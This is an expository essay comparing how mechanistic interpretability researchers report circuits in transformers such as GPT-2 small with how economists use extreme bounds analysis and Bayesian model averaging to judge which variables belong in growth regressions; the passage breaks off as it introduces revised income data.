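# Reporting interpretability results as distributions over explanations

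## Circuit claims and three kinds of uncertainty about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a network's weights and the values it computes on particular inputs, and try to recover the procedure behind a behaviour. They usually report a circuit, a small subgraph of the network that they claim carries out the behaviour. An explanation consists of a circuit and an account of what its parts compute. Most of this work is on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and much of it is on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

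Researchers normally report a circuit as a single graph. They could instead report a set of candidate explanations, each with a weight, and how often each component recurs among them. Economists did something similar with regressions of economic growth when they began to compute the probability that a variable belongs in the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that people increasingly propose interpretability techniques for safety audits and regulatory compliance. This makes it more important to decide which claims about model internals should count as established, and by what test.

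### The computational graph

A transformer turns each token (a piece of its input text) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP takes its input from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Because the outputs accumulate in this sum, any component can influence any later one, however many layers lie between them (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*).

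This gives a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every node downstream of it. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The count is high partly because each head has three inputs (query, key and value), each with its own edges. Any subset of the edges is a candidate circuit, so there are 2 to the power 32,491 candidates before anyone rules some out.

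### Score, average, cut

To look for a circuit, a researcher first needs a task, which consists of pairs of prompts and a metric. The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). A clean prompt says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely completions. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw score a model assigns to a word before the scores are converted to probabilities.

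The next step is to score the edges, which activation patching does experimentally in three runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores all activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then reruns one of the two prompts with a single activation swapped in from the other prompt's run. The score is the change in the metric. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

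This takes a separate run for every edge, so researchers often approximate. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned into a circuit-finding method, needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges together. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

(z′ − z) · g

where z is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. It is a straight-line guess at what patching would have done, and a rough one. On a task about completing Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found a weak correlation with exact patching (R² = 0.27) and effects overstated about twofold. Even so, averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC, an algorithm that patches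 edges one after another and prunes those with little effect.

EAP can fail when the loss is flat at the clean prompt, because the gradient is then near zero and the edge looks unimportant even if a full swap would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore replaced g with the average of the gradients at several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input (five in their experiments). They called this version EAP-IG, for integrated gradients.

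The second step averages each edge's scores over a dataset of prompt pairs, which assumes that the model uses the same mechanism on every pair. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that variants of a single task can yield circuits with limited edge overlap. It also reports that a circuit found on a mixture of variants can combine two mechanisms and still score about as well as circuits found separately for each variant.

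Finally, the researcher decides which edges to keep. Syed and colleagues kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores, which requires choosing k. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search and aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The edge just above the cutoff may have almost the same average score as the edge just below it, in which case a slight change in the averages swaps them. This last step can therefore turn small fluctuations in scores into large differences between graphs.

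### Ablation and faithfulness

The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness. Researchers ablate, or switch off, the rest of the network and measure how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Ablating an activation means replacing it with another value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value on another prompt, often the corrupted one.

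Replacing an activation with zero can push a model into states it never reaches in ordinary use. Using a mean or resampled value keeps the model closer to its usual range, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this removes only the information that varies between prompts. They show the consequence in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every prompt. Resampling changes nothing, so the edge is left out of the circuit, but zero ablation removes the positions, which the model needs, so the edge must be included. There are two correct circuits even though the program is fully known, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to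 do.

Hanna and colleagues compute faithfulness as follows. They run the model on clean prompts, but each node receives genuine inputs only along circuit edges and corrupted inputs along all others. If b is the full model's metric on clean prompts, b′ its metric on corrupted ones, and m the circuit's metric, the normalised score is

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

A score of 1 means the circuit recovers the whole behaviour, and 0 means it recovers none. With b = 4 and b′ = 0, a circuit that reaches 3.4 scores 0.85. Scores can also fall outside this range. The published IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference under its discoverers' procedure, but Miller and colleagues obtained values above 100% and below 0% using other defensible procedures.

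Faithfulness scores can favor the worse of two circuits of the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on four language-model tasks with four discovery methods. They scored faithfulness by how close the circuit's output probabilities came to the intact model's, and counted how often each circuit gave the intact model's answer on new prompts (on one task, how often it gave a valid answer). Depending on the method, faithfulness preferred the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is expected, since matching probabilities is different from matching answers and a tiny shift near a tie can flip an answer, but some of the reversals were large. Among circuits made by editing a reference circuit for comparing years, faithfulness measured with zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the preferred circuit was on average about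 25 percentage points worse. A high faithfulness score is therefore a reason to keep considering a circuit, but weak grounds for choosing it over a close alternative.

### A point estimate, and how to compare two of them

This process produces one graph, which is a point estimate in statistical terms, a single best guess from a finite sample under fixed settings. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers seldom attach any measure of uncertainty to it. Makou and colleagues also remark that earlier studies refer to "the IOI circuit", as if there were only one.

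Error bars on a graph need some measure of how far apart two graphs are. The usual choice is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and it tends to be lower than most readers expect because every mismatch enlarges the denominator. If two circuits each have n edges and share a fraction s of them, the overlap is sn and the union is (2 − s)n, so J = s/(2 − s) and s = 2J/(1 + J). An index of 0.56 means that the circuits share 72% of their edges, 0.80 means 89%, and 0.04 means 8%. As a baseline, two circuits that each contain a random 2% of the model's edges would have an index of about 0.01.

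The overlap index depends on which units are counted and how they are selected. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each prompt and measured the share of its units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% when the units were heads and MLPs, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of a model trained on proof steps. The versions appeared to share most of their selected attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The index also gives important and marginal edges equal weight, and Hanna and colleagues showed that circuits can overlap heavily and still differ in faithfulness.

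### Three meanings of "a distribution over circuits"

Suppose a researcher reports many circuits, with a frequency for each edge. The frequencies could represent how the circuits vary with the prompts, how they vary with the analyst's settings, or how strongly the researcher believes in rival explanations. These are easy to confuse because each gives an edge a number between 0 and 1.

*Resampled data.* The same analyst using the same method might find a different circuit in a different sample of prompts. The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by drawing a new dataset from the old one with replacement, rerunning the whole analysis, and repeating this about a hundred times. The share of runs that select an edge is its inclusion frequency. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) uses a variant that deletes prompts at random and treats each run as a vote. The method includes a component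 if the probability of its inclusion exceeds a threshold, excludes it if the probability of its exclusion does, and otherwise abstains. The paper proves that, at a chosen confidence level, the certified decisions would stay the same under any small number of edits to the dataset. The guarantee covers only edits to the data, so a different ablation could still produce a different circuit.

More data reduces this kind of uncertainty. Quadrupling the number of independent prompts halves the standard error of an average, and with enough prompts the pipeline returns the same graph every time, except when there are exact ties.

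*Analysts' choices* are a source of uncertainty because another competent analyst, given the same prompts, might have found a different circuit. The analyst chooses the corrupted prompts, ablation, metric, approximation, averaging method and cutoff. Li and Subramani held the prompts fixed and compared EAP-IG with a second attribution method, relevance patching. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23 over heads and MLPs, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. In this comparison, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

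*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) shows the effect of such choices at one stage of the work. It prunes a single graph under several threshold settings and records the share of settings in which each edge survives. Parekh states that this share is not a posterior probability. It depends on which settings are included, and adding a few strict ones would lower the share for weak edges without any new evidence about the model. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the choice of corrupted prompts by ranking components from gradients over paraphrases of the same prompt, though the analyst still decides how far down the ranking to cut.

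Using more prompts does not remove this gap, because the mean and median of skewed scores differ, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of each more precise.

*A posterior over rival explanations.* How credible is each explanation, given the evidence? An answer requires a list of candidates (the model space), a prior weight for each, and a rule for how probable each candidate makes the observations. For any two candidates, Bayes' theorem then gives

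posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one candidate divided by its probability under the other. An edge's posterior inclusion probability is the total posterior weight of all the candidates that contain it.

Data can move these odds only where the candidates predict different observations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list the candidates, and found incompatible explanations that met the field's criteria perfectly. If those criteria are the only evidence, the likelihood ratio between two such explanations is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many prompts are tested. This problem is called non-identifiability, and resolving it takes a different kind of experiment or a stricter criterion. So of the three spreads,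 only the one under resampled data is sure to shrink as prompts accumulate.

In their 2026 paper, Méloux and colleagues suggest that a set of bootstrapped circuits is a first approximation to a posterior over graphs, and they leave the true posterior to future work. The approximation seems poor in at least one case. If two circuits do equally well but the search procedure returns the same one in every bootstrap run, that circuit's edges all get an inclusion frequency of 1. A posterior that began with even odds would give 0.5 to each of those edges that the other circuit lacks.

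Circuits can also differ in structure while performing almost equally well. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models and found that they differed, even between repeated runs under the same conditions. Yet in all but the smallest model, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This result gives reason to doubt a claim that a particular edge belongs to the copying mechanism, but it can support the more limited claim that these models copy in the same way whether the tokens are rare or common.

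## Growth regressions: from surviving every specification to inclusion probabilities

Economists ran into a similar problem when they tried to explain why some countries grow faster than others. In 1960, output per worker was 15% of the American level in South Korea and 8% in Nigeria. By 2000 it had risen to 57% in South Korea and fallen to 2% in Nigeria, as Durlauf, Johnson and Temple (2004), in *Growth Econometrics*, show. The usual tool for explaining such differences is a regression across countries:

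growth = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ + ε

Here growth is a country's average annual growth rate over several decades, each x is a characteristic such as school enrolment or inflation, and ε is the part of growth that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much faster countries grow when x₁ is one unit higher and the other variables in the regression (the controls) stay the same. A coefficient is conventionally called significant if it is more than about two standard errors from zero.

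### Too many candidates

It is hard to decide which variables to include in a growth regression. Durlauf and colleagues collected 145 that economists had tried, about as many as there are countries with usable data. The vast majority had been significant in some published regression. They sorted the variables into 43 theories of growth, and each theory had at least one significant result supporting it. Some of these results reflect publication bias and data mining, but nobody can tell which ones from the published regressions.

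Theory does little to shorten the list, because theories of growth rarely contradict one another. Institutions and geography may both matter, for example. If all 43 theories are compatible, an economist can combine them in 2^43 ways, or nearly nine trillion. A single regression with every variable cannot be estimated once there are more variables than countries, and the estimates become very imprecise well before that point.

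The choice would matter less if coefficients stayed put when the controls changed, but they often move a great deal. Ericsson, in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, gives an artificial example. Suppose that the true relation is

y = w₁ − 3w₂ + noise

and that w₁ and w₂ have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5. A regression on both variables puts the coefficient on w₁ close to its true value of 1. If the economist leaves out w₂, the coefficient on w₁ absorbs half of the missing effect (0.5 × −3) and falls to about −0.5. The short regression gets the sign wrong, and nothing in its output gives the error away.

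### Extreme bounds analysis

Edward Leamer, an econometrician, proposed in 1983 that economists report how far an estimate can move when they change the controls. His method, extreme bounds analysis, starts from one coefficient of interest. The economist divides the other variables into "free" ones, which she believes have an effect and always includes, and "doubtful" ones, which she believes have none and may leave out. She then estimates the coefficient under every combination of the doubtful variables and notes the lowest and highest values. The result is fragile if this range includes zero and robust otherwise.

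In the full version, the combinations include weighted sums of the doubtful variables. Without them, the bounds would depend on an arbitrary choice, such as whether the economist enters exports and imports or exports and the trade balance. The full version takes little computation, since the bounds can be calculated from two regressions, one with all the doubtful variables and one with none.

Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, applied a variant of this test to growth regressions. Every regression contained four variables: initial income per head, the share of investment in GDP, secondary-school enrolment and population growth. To these they added the variable under test and up to three controls from a pool of seven, which gives at most 64 regressions per variable. The extreme bounds were the lowest value of the coefficient minus two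 standard errors and the highest value of the coefficient plus two standard errors across these regressions. A variable was robust only if both bounds lay on the same side of zero, so it had to be significant, with the same sign, in every regression.

Levine and Renelt found a robust positive correlation between growth and the investment share. Accounts differ slightly on what else was robust. Durlauf and colleagues add initial income, while Minier, in *Nonlinearities and Robustness in Growth Regressions*, adds initial income and secondary schooling. None of more than 30 other variables was robust, including measures of fiscal, monetary and trade policy. Some economists concluded that they could learn nothing about growth from cross-country regressions.

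That conclusion assumes that Levine and Renelt searched the right set of regressions. Every regression they ran gave a variable the same effect at all of its levels and in all countries. In 2007, Minier reran their procedure on the same data but let the effects vary. Government expenditure, income taxes and total trade became robust when she added a squared term for the variable being tested. Four fiscal variables became robust when she instead let a variable's effect depend on a country's initial income. Whether a variable counts as fragile therefore depends on which set of regressions is searched.

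### One bad regression

In *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, Sala-i-Martin (1997) made the more basic objection that if the estimates of a coefficient have any spread on both sides of zero, an economist who runs enough regressions is bound to find one in which the coefficient changes sign or loses significance. A single such regression is enough to fail the variable, even if it fits the data badly. Adding regressions can widen the bounds but never narrow them, so a more thorough search makes it harder for any variable to pass, including those that do affect growth.

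His own search was far larger than Levine and Renelt's. He kept three variables in every regression (income, life expectancy and primary-school enrolment, all in 1960) and tested 59 others. He combined each of these with every possible trio of the remaining 58, which makes 30,856 regressions per variable. By the extreme bounds test, 58 of the 59 were fragile. The exception was the share of the population that is Confucian, which is close to zero outside a few fast-growing East Asian economies and so mostly just identifies those economies.

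Sala-i-Martin tested initial income in the same way, and it failed even though it was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions. The investment rate also failed, despite being significant in 97% of regressions and having passed Levine and Renelt's test.

Ericsson's example shows that the test can also fail a variable whose effect is clear in the data. With 100 observations, the correct regression estimates the coefficient on w₁ at more than eight standard errors from zero. But the set also includes the regression without w₂, so the bounds run from about −0.5 to 1.0 and the result counts as fragile. Conversely, if every regression in the set omits the same important variable, they can all give the same wrong coefficient, which then counts as robust. Averaging would not help then, because it can only combine the regressions in the set.

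Durlauf and colleagues object to extreme bounds as a guide to decisions because a policymaker who followed the rule would adopt a policy only if it had a positive expected payoff under the least favourable model on the list. They find such extreme caution hard to justify. The rule does have the advantage of needing no weights, so a reader who distrusts an economist's judgement about which regressions are plausible can still accept a result that holds in all of them. But when there are tens of thousands of regressions, almost no result holds in every one.

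Sala-i-Martin's alternative was to look at the whole distribution of estimates. Take regression j, with coefficient bⱼ and standard error sⱼ, and draw a normal curve with that centre and spread. The share of the curve above zero is Φ(bⱼ/sⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A coefficient two standard errors above zero gives a share of 0.977, and a coefficient of exactly zero gives 0.5. He then averaged these shares across regressions:

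share above zero = Σⱼ ωⱼ Φ(bⱼ/sⱼ)

The weight ωⱼ is regression j's likelihood divided by the sum of all the likelihoods, so regressions that fit better count for more. For a variable with a negative effect, he used the share below zero. A regression with a weight of 0.001 can lower the total by at most 0.001, so it can no longer rule out a variable on its own.

Twenty-one of the 59 variables passed the threshold of 0.95, including equipment investment, the rule of law and the number of years an economy had been open to trade. Inflation, government spending and most measures of financial development did not pass.

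A few regressions with very high likelihoods can supply nearly all of the weighted result, as happened with the number of revolutions and coups. That variable was significant in fewer than 3% of its regressions, yet its share was 0.995 with likelihood weights and 0.70 with equal weights. Sala-i-Martin warned that a regression can fit well for bad reasons, for instance when growth also affects the explanatory variable. Slow growth could plausibly provoke coups. Durlauf and colleagues add that the averaged figure has no conventional statistical justification. The figure also does not show whether a variable belongs in the equation, since Sala-i-Martin included the tested variable in every regression.

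### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging directly assesses whether a variable belongs in a regression. It treats the choice of regression as another unknown and assigns a probability to each possible regression. Leamer described the procedure in 1978, five years before he proposed extreme bounds.

A model Mⱼ is a list of the variables in the regression, and every variable off the list has a coefficient of zero. With a prior probability P(Mⱼ) for each model and data y, Bayes' theorem gives

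P(Mⱼ | y) = P(Mⱼ) p(y | Mⱼ) / Σᵢ P(Mᵢ) p(y | Mᵢ)

The marginal likelihood, p(y | Mⱼ), is the probability of the data under model j, averaged over all possible values of the model's coefficients and weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. This averaging penalizes larger models. An extra variable cannot worsen the best fit, but it adds many possible coefficient values that fit badly. If the variable explains little, those values lower the average.

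For a variable x, the posterior inclusion probability is the same kind of sum as for an edge of a circuit:

PIP(x) = Σ P(Mⱼ | y), summed over the models that contain x

The averaged coefficient uses the same weights. If b̂ⱼ is the estimate of β in model j, with b̂ⱼ = 0 wherever the variable is absent, then

E(β | y) = Σⱼ P(Mⱼ | y) b̂ⱼ

and the variance around it is

Var(β | y) = Σⱼ P(Mⱼ | y) [ Var(β | y, Mⱼ) + (b̂ⱼ − E(β | y))² ]

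Inside the bracket, Var(β | y, Mⱼ) is the uncertainty of the estimate within one regression. The squared term measures how far that regression's estimate lies from the average, so the total variance grows when the estimates differ more. An economist who picks one regression and reports its standard error leaves out this variation between regressions.

Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, argues that averaging suits any question whose answer is not specific to one model, such as how much primary education raises growth. Choosing a single model makes more sense when the aim is to identify the true one and it is known to be among the candidates. In interpretability, "how much does this attention head matter for the behaviour?" is closer to the education question, while researchers who claim to have found the circuit assume that such a circuit exists.

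### Two variables that overlap

An invented example shows how the formulas work and how a list of inclusion probabilities can mislead. Suppose A and B are two largely overlapping measures of schooling, such as enrolment and average years of study. The four possible models have equal prior probabilities of 1/4, so each model's posterior probability is its marginal likelihood divided by the sum of all four, which is 45.

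| Variables in the model | Marginal likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.02 |
| A only | 20 | 0.44 |
| B only | 18 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 6 | 0.13 |

A model with either measure explains growth far better than a model with neither. Including both is worse than including just one, because the second measure adds little once the first is in the model and the penalty for model size increases.

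The inclusion probability of A is (20 + 6)/45 = 0.58, and that of B is (18 + 6)/45 = 0.53. Both started at 0.5, so the data have barely changed them. But the probability that at least one of them belongs is (20 + 18 + 6)/45 = 0.98, up from 0.75. The economist has good evidence that schooling belongs in the equation, but little evidence about which measure of it to include.

The two inclusion probabilities, 0.58 and 0.53, are not enough to work out the 0.98 probability that at least one of A and B is included. If A and B were included independently, that probability would be about 0.80. Without assuming independence, it could be anything from 0.58 to 1. The 0.98 comes from the joint distribution, which shows that A and B mostly substitute for each other. Two attention heads that do the same job would produce the same pattern if each tended to appear in an explanation only when the other was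 missing.

The averaged coefficient needs care for the same reason. Suppose A's coefficient is 1.0 when it appears alone and 0.5 when B is also present. Its average over all four models is (20 × 1.0 + 6 × 0.5)/45 = 0.51, and its average over only the two models that contain A is 23/26 = 0.88. The lower figure is better for predicting growth under this prior, while the higher one is for a reader who is already sure that A belongs.

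### Sixty-seven variables and 88 countries

Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, applied this approach to 67 variables and growth in 88 countries from 1960 to 1996. They mostly chose variables measured near 1960, partly to limit the chance that growth had caused them. In a single regression with all 67, only one variable was significant even at the 10% level, which is why they needed another method.

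A full Bayesian analysis requires a prior for the coefficients in every model, and 67 variables give about 1.5 × 10²⁰ models. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues avoided this by using an approximation that holds when the data contain much more information about the coefficients than the prior does. The estimates within each model are then those of ordinary least squares, and the weight of a model is

P(Mⱼ | y) ∝ P(Mⱼ) × T^(−kⱼ/2) × SSEⱼ^(−T/2)

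where T is the number of countries, kⱼ the number of variables in the model and SSEⱼ the sum of its squared errors. The last factor rewards fit and the middle one charges for size. With 88 countries, each extra variable divides the weight by √88, or about 9.4. To make up for that, it has to reduce the squared errors by about 5%.

The prior adds to the penalty for including a variable. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues expected a good model to contain about seven variables, like most published growth regressions, so they gave each variable a 7/67 chance of inclusion (0.104), independently of the others. With that prior, a variable has to reduce the squared errors by about 9.5% for the model with it to be as probable as the model without it. Making all models equally likely, which may sound more neutral, would have put more than 99% of the prior probability on regressions with 25 variables or more,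 because most of the possible models are large. They saw seven as reasonable but in some sense arbitrary, and other priors and revised data do change some of the results.

They could not run all 10²⁰ regressions, so they drew about 89 million at random, sampling more heavily from variables that had done well in an initial round. They called a variable significant if its inclusion probability exceeded the prior value of 0.104. Eighteen variables met this criterion. Another three fell just short, but their coefficients had a clear sign in the models that contained them. The remaining 46 had little support.

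The table gives some of their results. The last column shows how often each variable was significant when they drew regressions using only the prior, without regard to fit.

| Variable | Posterior inclusion probability | Share of regressions in which it was significant |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian country | 0.82 | 99% |
| Primary schooling, 1960 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Price of investment goods | 0.77 | 99% |
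| Income per head, 1960 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Share of land in the tropics | 0.56 | 59% |
| Years open to trade | 0.12 | 98% |
| Government consumption | 0.10 | 77% |
| Revolutions and coups | 0.03 | 7% |

The rule that produces 18 significant variables, many more than Levine and Renelt found, sets a low bar. A variable qualifies if the data raised its probability of inclusion, even if that probability remains low. Only the first five variables in the table have an inclusion probability above one half, so the other 13 are more likely to be out of the equation than in it. Government consumption qualifies with a probability that equals the prior to three decimal places. It would be too strong to describe most of the 18 as established.

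The share of regressions in which a variable is significant is a poor substitute for the probability that it belongs in the model, and the two figures can differ sharply. Years of openness was significant in 98% of regressions, but its inclusion probability is only 0.12. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues suggest that it may act as a catch-all for other influences, which would explain why it adds little to regressions that already fit well. Initial income was significant in only 30% of regressions but has a higher inclusion probability, because the regressions in which it did badly also fitted badly and received little weight.

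Revolutions and coups had a weighted share of 0.995 in 1997 but an inclusion probability of 0.03 in the 2004 analysis. The data and the set of models had changed, and the two figures also measure different things. Sala-i-Martin's 1997 figure measures confidence in the sign of the coefficient, given that the variable is in the regression. In the 2004 analysis, the equivalent figure for revolutions and coups was still 0.88. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of an effect and still have little reason to think that the variable belongs in the regression.

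In the models that include primary schooling, a rise of 10 percentage points in enrolment is associated with 0.27 percentage points more growth a year. Multiplying this by the inclusion probability gives the average across all models, about 0.21. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about which controls to use, but it does not show that schooling causes growth.

An inclusion probability can also hide how much a result depends on a single country. The share of mining in GDP is one of the 18, with a probability of 0.12. Its coefficient is positive, even though many economists expect mineral wealth to slow growth. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues trace the result largely to Botswana, which discovered diamonds in the 1960s and then grew very fast.

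### How far the analyses agree

Fernandez, Ley and Steel (2001), in *Model uncertainty in cross-country growth regressions*, had already carried out a fully Bayesian analysis, with explicit priors on the coefficients, using data from Sala-i-Martin's 1997 study. They found the posterior probability spread widely over many models, so even a well-chosen single regression would have represented only a small part of what the data supported. Averaging over models also gave better predictions for data held back from the analysis. They broadly agreed with Sala-i-Martin, against Levine and Renelt, that some variables do matter for growth.

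The 2004 analysis reached the same broad conclusion with a different treatment of the priors. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues criticised earlier fully Bayesian work for using essentially arbitrary priors on the coefficients, whose effect nobody had examined. Their method requires choosing one main number, the expected size of the model, which readers can understand and vary. The agreement is some reassurance that the optimistic conclusion does not depend on one way of computing the weights. It is weaker than two independent confirmations would be, because the data sets overlap and both analyses assume linear effects.

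Model averaging has also softened disputes between schools of thought. Steel describes influential papers that each considered a limited set of models. Some concluded that institutional quality was the only robust driver of development, while another found that trade dominated. Later studies that averaged over a wider set of models found support for institutions, trade and geography.

Sala-i-Martin and colleagues left the investment share, Levine and Renelt's main survivor, out of their 67 variables. They report that when they added it, with the price of investment goods also among the candidates, it became insignificant and took the "wrong" sign. This does not quite contradict the 1992 result, because the variable was different. Levine and Renelt used the average share over the whole period, which fast growth might itself have raised, whereas the 2004 analysis used the share in 1961. The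 candidates also overlap, since cheap investment goods presumably encourage investment. As in the example with A and B, the evidence that something about investment belongs in the equation could be stronger than the evidence for any one measure of it. Checking this would require adding up the probabilities of all the models that contain at least one such measure.

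## Growth regressions under other priors and revised data

The 2004 study of 67 variables and the earlier analysis by Fernandez, Ley and Steel reached similar conclusions from quite different priors. In *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging*, Ley and Steel (2008) found that this similarity was mostly an accident. The results depend heavily on two priors, one for the size of the coefficients and one for the number of variables in the model, and the two studies differed on both in ways that nearly cancelled out.

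### What one more variable costs

Most of this literature uses the g-prior, named after a scale factor g that the analyst chooses. It centres every coefficient on zero and gives it a variance g times that of its least-squares estimate. The prior standard deviation is therefore √g standard errors, which is about 9 when g = 88 (the number of countries) and 67 when g = 67² = 4,489 (the square of the number of candidate variables). Steel gives the resulting marginal likelihood as

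p(y | Mⱼ) ∝ (1 + g)^((T − 1 − kⱼ)/2) × [1 + g(1 − Rⱼ²)]^(−(T − 1)/2)

where T and kⱼ are again the numbers of countries and variables, and Rⱼ² is the share of the variation in growth that model j explains. Suppose an economist adds a variable that explains nothing. R² stays the same, so the second factor does not change. The exponent of the first factor falls by one half, which multiplies the marginal likelihood by

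(1 + g)^(−1/2)

Adding a useless variable divides a model's weight by about 9 when g = 88 and by 67 when g = 4,489. The penalty is larger under the wider prior because that prior puts more of its probability on coefficient values that fit badly. As g goes to infinity, the penalty grows without limit and the model with no variables gets all the weight whatever the data, so a very vague prior on the coefficients is far from neutral between models.

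This is easy to miss if one checks only whether the coefficients within a model change, because g hardly affects them. Each coefficient's posterior mean is its least-squares estimate multiplied by g/(1 + g), which is 0.989 for g = 88 and 0.9998 for g = 4,489.

The prior on model size adds its own charge. If each variable has a fixed inclusion probability w, an extra variable multiplies the prior odds by w/(1 − w). That is 1 for w = 1/2, and 7/60 for the 7/67 that Sala-i-Martin and colleagues used. Multiplying the two charges gives the total effect of a useless variable on a model's posterior odds:

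| | w = 1/2 | w = 7/67 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 88 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| g = 4,489 | 0.015 | 0.0017 |

The settings of Fernandez and colleagues, applied to the 67 variables, are in the bottom left cell (0.015), and those of Sala-i-Martin and colleagues correspond closely to the top right (0.012). Steel also shows how close the two are in terms of fit. If a regression with seven variables has an R² of 0.75, adding an eighth has to raise it to 0.773 under one pair of settings and 0.775 under the other for the two models to be equally probable. The other two cells differ by a factor of about 60, so those settings would not have produced matching results.

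### An uncertain inclusion probability

Fixing the inclusion probability w also puts most of the prior probability on a narrow range of model sizes. The expected number of variables is 7 with a standard deviation of 2.5 when w = 7/67, and 33.5 with a standard deviation of 4.1 when w = 1/2.

Ley and Steel recommend treating w as unknown and giving it a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and (k − m)/m, where k is the number of candidate variables and m is the expected model size. The analyst still chooses only m. For m = 7, the standard deviation of the model size rises to 6.7. For m = 33.5, every size from 0 to 67 is equally likely.

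The choice of m matters much less when w is random. With fixed w, the prior odds in favour of a particular 10-variable model over a particular 20-variable one are about 2 billion to 1 for m = 7 and even for m = 33.5. With random w, they are about 900,000 to 1 and 230,000 to 1. At m = 33.5, random w makes all model sizes equally likely, but it still favours the smaller model because the probability of each size is shared among all models of that size, and there are about 230,000 times as many 20-variable models as 10-variable ones. This works as a correction for searching. Steel reports that adding useless candidates to the list lowers the variables' inclusion probabilities under random w, whereas fixed w makes no such adjustment.

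### The two schooling measures again

In the example of two overlapping measures of schooling, A and B, each had a prior inclusion probability of 0.5. Suppose it is 0.1 instead, independently for each, and the marginal likelihoods stay the same.

| Variables in the model | Prior | Marginal likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| A only | 0.09 | 20 | 1.80 | 0.42 |
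| B only | 0.09 | 18 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| A and B | 0.01 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The inclusion probability of A falls from 0.58 to 0.43 and that of B from 0.53 to 0.39, so each is now more likely to be excluded than included. The probability that at least one is included falls from 0.98 to 0.81.

The apparent strength of the evidence for A also changes. Under the equal prior, the data raised A's probability only from 0.50 to 0.58, but here they raise it from 0.10 to 0.43. B is usually absent under this prior, so A is mostly compared with the empty model, and the data strongly favor A. Under the equal prior, B is present half the time, so leaving A out makes little difference. The evidence for including at least one schooling variable changes less, with the data multiplying the odds by about 15 under the equal prior and about 18 under this one.

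Steel points out that more data need not remove the effect of the prior. Suppose two economists have the same data, but one uses a prior on a coefficient that is ten times as wide as the other's. If both priors are wide compared with the effect, the economist with the wider prior gets a likelihood ratio in favour of the variable that is about a tenth as large, whether they have a hundred observations or a million.

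Whether this matters depends on whether the variable has a real effect. If it does, the evidence for it grows exponentially with the sample size and soon outweighs a factor of ten. If it doesn't, the evidence against it grows only with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting the same factor takes a hundred times as much data.

### Three versions of the same income data

Economists cannot enlarge their sample of countries, but they do get revised data for it. Growth regressions usually use the Penn World Table, which provides internationally comparable income estimates. Its compilers revise it to correct errors, improve the national accounts data and add new price benchmarks.

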